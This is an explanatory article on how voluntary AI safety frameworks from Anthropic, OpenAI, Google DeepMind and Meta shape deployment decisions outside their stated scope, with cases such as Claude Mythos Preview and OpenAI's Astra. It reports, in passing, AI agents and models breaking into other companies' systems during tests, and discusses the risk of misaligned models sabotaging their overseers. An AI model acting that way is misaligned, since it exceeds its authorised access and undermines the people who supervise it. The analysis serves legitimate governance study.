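# How voluntary AI safety frameworks influence deployment decisions beyond their stated scope

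## What are voluntary AI safety frameworks, and what do they say they cover?

An AI safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its most capable AI models, such as a chatbot helping an amateur build a biological weapon or an AI system sabotaging the people who supervise it. Separate rules usually cover everyday problems such as misinformation, fraud and hateful content. Published frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework.

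The frameworks are voluntary in that companies began writing them without being legally required to, and can rewrite them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Some governments have since begun to require such documents.

Each company also limits its framework to certain dangers, certain models, and certain points between training and release. These limits are the framework's stated scope. Anyone who claims that a framework influenced a decision outside its scope has to know where the scope ends, which is clearer in some frameworks than in others.

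### How the if-then structure works

In its first policy, Anthropic tried to write rules for dangers that did not yet exist but might appear within a model generation or two. When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described these rules as conditional, or if-then, commitments. If a model exceeds a given level of ability, the company must put stricter protections in place.

The company tests a model, compares the results with a capability threshold, applies stronger safeguards if the results show they are needed, and decides whether to release the model or continue developing it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which existing protections are no longer enough. Safeguards include filters on what the model will answer, limits on who may use it, monitoring, and defences against theft of the model.

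Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in version 2.2, set out these steps in detail. It grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline for every model at the time, and ASL-3 was the next level up. Each level had a deployment standard to guard against misuse and a security standard to guard against theft. Anthropic had to show that a model fell well short of the threshold. If it could not, it would tighten protections as though the model had crossed the threshold, even without proof that the model was dangerous.

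Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 of its policy took effect, illustrates the procedure. Under the policy, Anthropic first does a quick screening to see whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it tested in full. A model meets this bar if it has four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines training compute with improvements in algorithms, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. A model that meets neither condition needs no further tests. Opus 4 belonged to a new generation and went on to the comprehensive assessment.

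The relevant threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would meet it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so the stricter bundle of safeguards applied.

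Anthropic then had to check that its new protections were good enough. The deployment safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. They relied mainly on classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for weapons-related content. The security safeguards had to make it very hard for attackers without state backing to steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anthropic also had to run a follow-up assessment to confirm that Opus 4 did not need the still higher ASL-4. The policy allowed release once these checks were done. If the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic would have had to reduce the risk through interim measures or restrict the model.

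### Kinds of deployment

A company can deploy a model by making it available to the public (general release), giving selected outside users access (limited release), or having its own staff and systems use it (internal deployment). OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the process into research inside sealed-off test environments, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

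A framework that governed only general release would not cover internal deployment, even though a model can do damage before any customer sees it. Employees may work with a version that has fewer restrictions, and a thief can copy weights that the company has never released. Anthropic's 2025 deployment standards therefore covered employees as well as customers.

### From one company to a dozen

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy followed the general approach of a scheme from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its own safety framework in May 2024.

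Anthropic counts both frameworks as successes of its policy and says they came within a few months of its announcement, though Google DeepMind's came about eight months after. METR was also promoting the general idea widely, so the order of publication does not by itself show that one company influenced the others.

Governments then encouraged the practice, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks that defined intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. Meta published its framework in February 2025, around the deadline the signatories had accepted. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

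### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. Version 2.0, in October 2024, introduced the capability thresholds and changed the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) from labels for models to labels for sets of protections. It added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and downgraded autonomous replication (roughly, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help) from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a checkpoint that prompts more testing. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme. Version 2.2 removed the requirement that the ASL-3 security standard protect against theft by sophisticated insiders.

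In all of these editions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The promise made no exception for what rivals were doing, so it implied that the company would pause alone if it had to.

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that implication. Anthropic now separates the measures it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. It cited a collective action problem, in which a pause by one developer might let less careful developers set the pace.

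Anthropic still has some duty to delay, but it depends on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it must delay until it matches them. In all other cases a pause is optional, and version 3.1 (April 2026) clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

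That clarification makes the policy's influence harder to study. Since February 2026, the policy has permitted almost any cautious action but required few, so a decision to withhold a model may be consistent with the policy even if the policy did not require it.

The rewrite also created two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for improving protections, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead.

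### The current Anthropic text

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. It was still the text that Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article of 12 November, treated as the company's policy. It has thresholds in four areas:

- Non-novel chemical and biological weapons: a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
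- Novel chemical and biological weapons: a model that can replace the scarce experts without whom even a well-funded team could not develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: systems with wide access to sensitive assets, on which people rely heavily, and with enough independence and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
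- Automated research and development: AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research itself.

The table of thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has no entry for offensive cyber ability. In version 2.2, Anthropic had kept cyber operations on a watch list, without a threshold. It promised specialised tests before or after release, and said it would consider tiered access or phased deployment for models with advanced abilities. The version 3.4 table also omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which the 2025 thresholds grouped with chemical and biological ones.

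Anthropic's policy can cover risks outside the four areas it lists. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk broadly, as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. A Risk Report must discuss at least the four areas, and the Responsible Scaling Officer has authority to make judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. A severe enough cyber risk could therefore be covered, but a model's hacking ability does not by itself cross any of the policy's thresholds or trigger the associated safeguards.

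Anthropic calls the policy "only one part of our overall approach to safety" and points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts for non-catastrophic risks. It says it wants to keep the document focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that go further.

Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide on any resulting plans for development or deployment. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway.

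Risk Reports cover all publicly deployed models, as well as internal models that could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those in earlier reports. Anthropic does not publish one with each launch, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Compared with 2025, the policy relies less on checks that each model must pass and more on a periodic argument that outsiders can read.

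Anthropic's threshold for automated research has moved far from a simple test score. The company considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration looks likely.

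Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published report on that model's abilities, tests and safeguards, is dated the day before. In it, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.

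Outside reviewers had already considered this a close call. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. By Zinner's account, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

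Under the policy, a model becomes "highly capable" when Anthropic concludes that it crosses this threshold. The competitor-dependent promises then apply, and any Risk Report with significant redactions must have outside review. Because the November finding is based on future models, it is unclear whether any existing model counts as "highly capable."

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers three "Tracked Categories" of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

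Each category has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could create new ones. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and execute a new kind of attack given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

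OpenAI applied the upper level to an unreleased model called Astra in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the model. It had reached that view the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and expert judgement. As with Opus 4 and weapons, the danger had not been demonstrated, but it could not be ruled out.

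The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks. The first version had set a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. To be tracked, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, and OpenAI held that persuasion did not meet these criteria. The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that manipulation may need a response from all of society, but that OpenAI is still responsible for its share.

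An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices line up with new legal requirements, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a new version of OpenAI's safety framework was on the way, after the company's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. But by November OpenAI was describing new safety cases, meaning structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and stricter evidence requirements during training, so the published framework is an incomplete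 guide to OpenAI's rules in late 2026.

### The four scopes side by side

Google DeepMind and Meta use the same conditional logic with different lists. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. Its framework calls for halting development at the highest risk level and not releasing the model at the level below. The table describes their 2025 editions, and later revisions may differ.

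| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Meta (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | Chemical and biological weapons, non-novel and novel; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons |
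| Models and stages | All publicly deployed models; internal models with significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research | Frontier models bound for release; agents that substantially advance the frontier of ability, including major ones deployed only internally; development too at Critical | Frontier models at external release; large-scale internal use for some research abilities | Frontier models in development and at release |
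| Decisions governed | Whether to continue development and deployment; which safeguards to maintain; what to publish | Whether safeguards suffice for deployment or, at Critical, for further development | Whether safeguards suffice for deployment; how to secure model weights | Whether to release, restrict access or stop development |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust also approve if marginal risk is central | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; a board committee oversees | Company governance bodies | Senior leadership, after internal review |
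| Outside the scope | Non-catastrophic harms; no threshold for cyber ability | Persuasion; other harms that fail the criteria for tracking | Less severe harms, which fall under Google's other AI policies | Non-catastrophic harms; risks that the model does not uniquely enable |

The frameworks' lists of covered risks differ most clearly on hacking and manipulation. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta withholds a model because of its hacking skills, it is applying its framework. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold that covers such a decision. Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation, which OpenAI removed from its own framework five months before Google DeepMind's edition came out.

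## How can influence beyond a framework's scope be recognised?

Spillover is the influence of a safety framework on a decision outside its stated scope. A claim of spillover therefore needs evidence that the decision fell outside the scope and that the framework affected what the company did.

A decision is outside a framework's scope if it falls outside any one of the framework's limits. Suppose a framework covers cyberattacks, but only at public release. If the company uses the framework's cyberattack threshold to decide whether its own employees may use a model, that is spillover, even though the framework covers cyberattacks.

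### What spillover is not

The easiest mistake is to count ordinary compliance as influence beyond a framework's scope, such as OpenAI restricting a model for hacking skills that its framework covers. Some indirect effects are also within scope. Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that when he helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, one goal was to create forcing functions, public requirements that make an organisation do work it might otherwise postpone. If a company hurries to build weapons filters because its policy forbids training a stronger model without them, the policy is having its intended effect on a risk it covers.

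Companies also apply frameworks before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold does not put the decision outside the framework's scope.

Finally, companies can hold back a model out of a general concern for safety. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019, more than four years before it published a framework. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi attributes the delay to a general precautionary principle, because OpenAI did not know what effect text on demand would have. A cautious decision by a company with a framework is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the framework influenced the decision.

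### Five forms of spillover

- Extension by analogy: a company applies the framework's standards to a risk or model it does not cover. For example, a company with no threshold for manipulation withholds a persuasive chatbot until its safeguards meet the standard it set for weapons.
- Reuse of machinery: teams, tests, filters or review steps built for the framework serve other decisions. For example, engineers adapt a filter for questions about pathogens so that it also catches requests for help with fraud.
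- Permission effect: people treat a pass on the framework's tests as clearance for harms those tests did not examine. For example, a product team launches a companion app for teenagers without a child-safety review because the underlying model passed its weapons and hacking tests.
- Threshold avoidance: the wish not to trigger the framework's requirements shapes other choices. For example, a company splits one large upgrade into several small releases so that none of them needs a full assessment.
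- Outside adoption: rivals, customers, lawmakers or courts use the framework for their own purposes. For example, a hospital group decides to buy only from AI companies that have published one.

Spillover can make a company less careful as well as more careful. For example, an app for teenagers can get less scrutiny before release because the company has already tested the model for weapons risks.

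Real examples are rarely as clear as these. The contents list of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that the company no longer tracks under its Preparedness Framework. This looks like reuse of machinery, because the newer document applies parts of the Preparedness Framework. But the legal requirements behind the newer document could explain the work on manipulation even if the voluntary framework had never existed.

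Threshold avoidance has a similar problem. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the 2026 rewrite by the research organisation GovAI, describes an incentive under Anthropic's old policy not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly protections or even a pause. This doesn't prove that anyone acted on the incentive, and declaring a threshold is also a decision that the policy governs. The incentive would cause spillover only if it affected choices outside the policy, such as which products to build.

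### Three tests

The first test is whether the text requires the decision. If it does, the company was complying and there is no spillover to explain.

To recognise influence beyond a framework's scope, a reader needs the version that was in force on the day of the decision, and it can be hard to establish which version that was. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies. For eight of the pairs, the company had published some account of its changes. These accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, meaning changes to what a commitment covered, how strongly it bound the company, or similar features. Even when naming the general kind of change counted as identifying it, 30% were missing. Companies also replaced nine files with altered text at the same web address or under the same version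 label.

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Someone working from an old text will therefore tend to overestimate what the company had to do, and may mistake spillover for compliance. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 did not identify some changes, among them the end of its commitment to keep the watch list that had included cyber operations. Zhu used language models to help code the changes, and no other human coded them independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

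Vague wording makes influence hard to recognise even when it is clear which version of a framework applied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that risk thresholds are often implicit and show only in the company's response, such as a delayed release. If a delay is the only evidence of where the threshold was, nobody can check whether the threshold called for it. A reader can conclude at most that the framework permitted the decision, which leaves spillover possible but unproven.

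The second test is whether the decision-makers cited the framework or the company used its process. Minutes and emails written at the time are good evidence. A press release is weaker evidence because a company gains by presenting a delay as principled. A framework may have had influence even if nobody mentioned it, since staff may follow a habit without saying where it came from. A denial may also rule out only one kind of influence. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its policy's requirements were not the reason for withholding general release, but the policy could still have influenced the decision in some other way.

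The third test is whether the decision would probably have been different without the framework. It can help to compare the decision with how the company handled a similar risk before it adopted the framework, or with how a competitor without one handled a similar model. A framework can also change how long a delay lasts, which safeguards the company adds or how many people get access, even if it doesn't change whether the model is released.

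A decision that seems to show a framework's influence beyond its scope can have at least six other causes: a shared safety culture, a legal duty, commercial advantage, scarce computing power, government pressure and the wish for publicity. Safety culture is the hardest to separate from the framework, because the people who wrote the framework may also be the ones deciding about the model, and their caution could explain both. Several causes may also act at once, so evidence for one weakens the case for the framework's influence without necessarily ruling it out.

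### An invented case: the voice-cloning model

Suppose a company's framework covers biology, cyber and automated AI research, much like the three categories OpenAI tracks. The company trains a model that can clone a person's voice convincingly. The framework's review committee examines the model and delays its release by four weeks.

The framework's text does not seem to require the delay, because voice cloning is not on the list. But the company would have been applying its framework within its terms if the committee had found that attackers could use cloned voices to trick employees into giving up passwords, on a scale that met the cyber threshold. The same would be true if the model had not finished the biology tests that every new model must pass. A clause giving the committee authority over any severe risk could also bring the delay inside the scope.

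The committee's involvement shows that the company used the framework's process, but this is weak evidence of influence if the same committee reviews every launch. Its minutes could show which form of spillover took place. If members wrote that they could not rule out mass fraud and would therefore hold the model to their standard for cyber risks, they extended the framework by analogy. If they applied the company's ordinary fraud rules and used only the framework's meeting and testers, they reused its review process.

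So far, nothing shows what would have happened without the framework. If the company's fraud team had already ordered a four-week delay and could enforce it, the committee made no difference. If the fraud team had wanted only two weeks, the committee's involvement might account for the other two. The case for influence would be much stronger if, before the committee existed, the fraud team had objected to a similar model and the company had launched it anyway.

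On the facts given, reuse of machinery is plausible but not established. An investigator would also have to check the rival explanations.

| Rival explanation | How it could account for the four weeks | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety culture | Senior staff distrust impersonation tools and would have stopped the launch anyway | They delayed similar models before the framework existed |
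| Legal duty | Lawyers need time to check the rules on impersonation and personal data | A legal memo sets the new launch date |
| Commercial advantage | The company wants to launch the model together with a paid product | Sales plans gave the later date before the committee met |
| Scarce computing power | The company has too few chips to serve the expected users | The launch follows the arrival of new capacity |
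| Government pressure | Officials ask the company to wait until after an election | Their request came before the committee's decision |
| Publicity | A delay makes the model look powerful and the company responsible | Press staff planned the announcement before the review began |

The same committee could also have made the company less careful. Suppose it cleared the model on biology, cyber and automated research, and the product team then cancelled a planned fraud review because "the committee approved it". Outsiders would find this permission effect harder to detect than the delay, because companies do not usually announce the reviews they skipped.

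### What the scoring studies measure

Two large studies have scored companies' voluntary safety promises, but neither measures spillover.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators for each company, which gave 480 scores. Two of the researchers scored every item independently, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

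The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Companies scored poorly on protecting model weights, and the paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another.

A high score can mean that a company kept its promise without changing anything. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling audio and images, but many of them had nothing to label because they did not make audio or image models. All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed second, and the researchers suspect that the early signers' existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

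The scores are also weak evidence about release decisions. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) noted that the commitments did not explain how safety test results should inform deployment decisions. A company could therefore run every promised test and release the model regardless of the results. Anything a company did to fulfil a commitment was also within that commitment's terms, whereas spillover concerns decisions outside them.

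In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues compared twelve company frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, not the 2026 rewrite.

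The researchers scored only the documents and did not examine what companies did in practice. They credited a framework for describing a process without judging whether the process was any good. They acknowledge that a careful company with a thin document could score below a careless one with a detailed document. They also mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite its framework's commitment to share evaluation results.

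Spillover might be needed when a previously unknown risk appears. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero for describing how the company would identify such risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%, so these companies have little written guidance for a new danger. A company might extend its framework to cover the danger, use another policy or do nothing, and the framework's score would be the same in each case.

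No published study appears to have measured whether AI safety frameworks change release decisions outside their scope, but researchers have studied the equivalent question in environmental policy. *Spillover Effects of Voluntary Environmental Programs on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Henriques, Husted and Montiel, 2012) compares two voluntary schemes in Mexico, the international standard ISO 14001 and a local programme called Clean Industry. The schemes differed in how strict they were and whether they could punish violators. Both targeted toxic emissions but not greenhouse gases, and Clean Industry did better on both kinds of emissions.

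Such comparisons must account for the possibility that better-behaved companies choose to join. *Voluntary environmental regulation in developing countries* (2010), a separate study of Clean Industry covering more than 100,000 facilities, cites research from richer countries suggesting that voluntary schemes sometimes fail because they mainly attract firms that were already fairly clean. AI companies with strong frameworks may likewise have been cautious before they adopted them.

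An AI version of the Mexican study would compare companies with stricter and looser frameworks on a decision that neither framework covers, such as how long to delay a model that is good at impersonation. It would have far less data, because only about a dozen companies have frameworks and outsiders seldom learn about delays that a company considered and rejected. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, faced a similar limit when rating six ways of governing AI, including voluntary commitments by leading developers, and warned that six cases could suggest patterns but not establish causes. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report whether a commitment led them to act differently than they otherwise would have. To reveal spillover, those reports would also have to cover decisions that the commitment did not mention.

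## When have companies held back models without their framework requiring it?

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back or restricted models between May 2025 and November 2026. Sometimes the company's framework required the restriction. In other cases the company gave a reason its framework does not list, or went further than the framework required. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies, often in a few sentences written for the public.

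A company can be more cautious than its framework requires and still act within the framework's scope. For example, Anthropic's policy covers sabotage by misaligned AI. If Anthropic delays a model to reduce that risk, the delay is not spillover, even if no clause requires it.

### Holds that a framework or a government explains

Anthropic was following its policy when it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. The requirement to add safeguards unless it could rule this out dated from October 2024, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Before then, Anthropic had relied on tests specified in advance.

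The policy also seems to have changed what Anthropic did. In the same month, seven months before Opus 4, Anthropic published plans for the safeguards it expected to need, including access controls, filters that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring programs that look for threats afterwards, and procedures for detecting and patching jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions). A company that began designing its filters only after it had a dangerous model would probably have faced a longer delay. None of this is spillover, though, because weapons and public release are both within the policy's scope.

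OpenAI was also applying its framework in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. If it restricted the model because of its hacking ability, it would therefore also be complying with the framework.

The same goes for Google and Meta, whose frameworks both list cyberattacks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. In September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfigured test let it reach the internet. If either company withheld a model over such an incident, it would be responding to a risk that its framework covers.

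Some holds result from government pressure rather than the company's own decision. In *AI #173*, thezvi described a pause in June 2026 during which the Trump administration's position was that Anthropic could bring its Fable model back online once it had fixed a jailbreak. thezvi thought Anthropic could not meet this condition, because nobody can separate offensive from defensive coding skill that finely. Whether or not that is right, government pressure is enough to explain why the model stayed offline.

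### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave some organisations that maintain important software infrastructure access to the model only for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview attributes the decision to hold the model back largely to its hacking ability. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability could help defenders find and repair flaws or help attackers break in, so Anthropic decided to give defenders the model first.

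Anthropic adds in a footnote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which had taken effect five days earlier, supports this, as its table of thresholds has no row for cyber ability.

The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how Mythos Preview changed the analysis in its latest Risk Report, because the model was significantly more capable than those in the report. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models. It expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though it was substantially uncertain about this.

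Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. This judgement mattered because Anthropic's remaining duties to delay apply only to models that cross it, and even then depend on what competitors are doing.

The policy defines catastrophic risk broadly enough that it might cover a tool that can break into most of the world's browsers. The Responsible Scaling Officer could have interpreted it that way, but the footnote shows that Anthropic did not.

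People can draw opposite conclusions from the footnote. One is that the framework failed to govern the decision that mattered. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under the framework and found nothing that barred selling it to the public. The company's leaders kept it off the market on their own judgement, and other leaders could have released it without breaking the policy.

Anthropic had foreseen the danger of hacking and kept cyber operations on a watch list until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It revised the policy again on 2 April, when it presumably knew about the hacking results, and three more times by July. The policy still has no cyber threshold, so the omission looks deliberate.

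The other conclusion is that Anthropic went beyond its policy. On this view, the framework sets a minimum, and a careful company will sometimes do more. Anthropic also didn't treat low ratings on the listed dangers as permission to release the model, which is evidence against a permission effect at Anthropic, at least for a danger this obvious.

Both conclusions fit the facts, but they lead to different expectations for the next dangerous model. The policy is little help in predicting how Anthropic will handle that model, because the company was free to release Mythos Preview and remains free to release a successor. The first conclusion therefore matters more to anyone who relies on the policy as a public promise. It does not explain where Anthropic's extra caution came from, and the policy is one possible source.

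The best evidence for the framework's influence is the old watch list, under which Anthropic had promised specialised cyber tests and raised the possibility of tiered access. In April 2026, after the watch list had lapsed, Anthropic ran such tests and limited access to selected partners. Employees who had worked with the list may well have followed the same plan.

The partner programme also resembles Anthropic's safeguards against weapons. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to let trusted partners use a model with adjusted restrictions, after vetting their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their intended use was. Project Glasswing selected organisations that help protect widely used software and limited them to that purpose. This would be reuse of machinery if employees adapted the earlier system, and extension by analogy if they also reasoned that hacking deserved the same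 standard as weapons.

But giving a dangerous tool to trusted people first is an obvious idea that a company could reach without a framework. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 years before it had a framework. The resemblance means the framework could have been the source, but nothing in Anthropic's card confirms that it was.

Anthropic ran much of its framework's process on Mythos Preview. It carried out the framework's evaluations and, for the first time, published a system card for a model it was not making generally available. It said it wanted to document and learn from the model while developing the next generation of general-access models and their safeguards. It also held a 24-hour internal alignment review before employees could use an early version widely.

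The cyber results, however, are in a separate chapter from the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Outside testers, including government organisations, examined hacking and harmful manipulation, neither of which has a threshold in the policy. The card also covers tests under Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document it uses for legal duties. The footnote rules out only the Responsible Scaling Policy as a source of requirements, so a legal duty could still have played some part.

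In version 3.4 of the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The changelog lists no change to those duties after April. If they already applied, the officer should have reviewed any major contracts with the Glasswing partners. Notes from that review could show whether anyone reasoned from the policy or only checked that nothing conflicted with it.

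Anthropic's account of holding back Mythos weakens the case that it did so for commercial advantage. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, quotes an October 2026 post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months over its rivals. This is his own estimate, made months later to defend the company's record. Still, a company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen a shorter delay.

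Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though the thresholds in its safety framework did not require it to. The framework may well have influenced how Anthropic arranged access and what it published, but little evidence suggests that it determined whether the public got the model. A developer with no framework would still have had good reason to hesitate over releasing a system that could break into major browsers on its own.

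### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February 2026, two months before the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people or systems around it. Anthropic did not hold Opus 4.6 back, but this extra safety work shows its framework's influence much more clearly than the Mythos Preview case does.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was still in force, required a written report for any model that crossed AI R&D-4, the lower of the two thresholds for automated research. In it, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic wrote the report for Opus 4.6 even though it had determined that the model had not crossed the threshold.

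Anthropic said that ruling out the threshold with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. For this reason, when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It kept that promise with its report on Opus 4.6.

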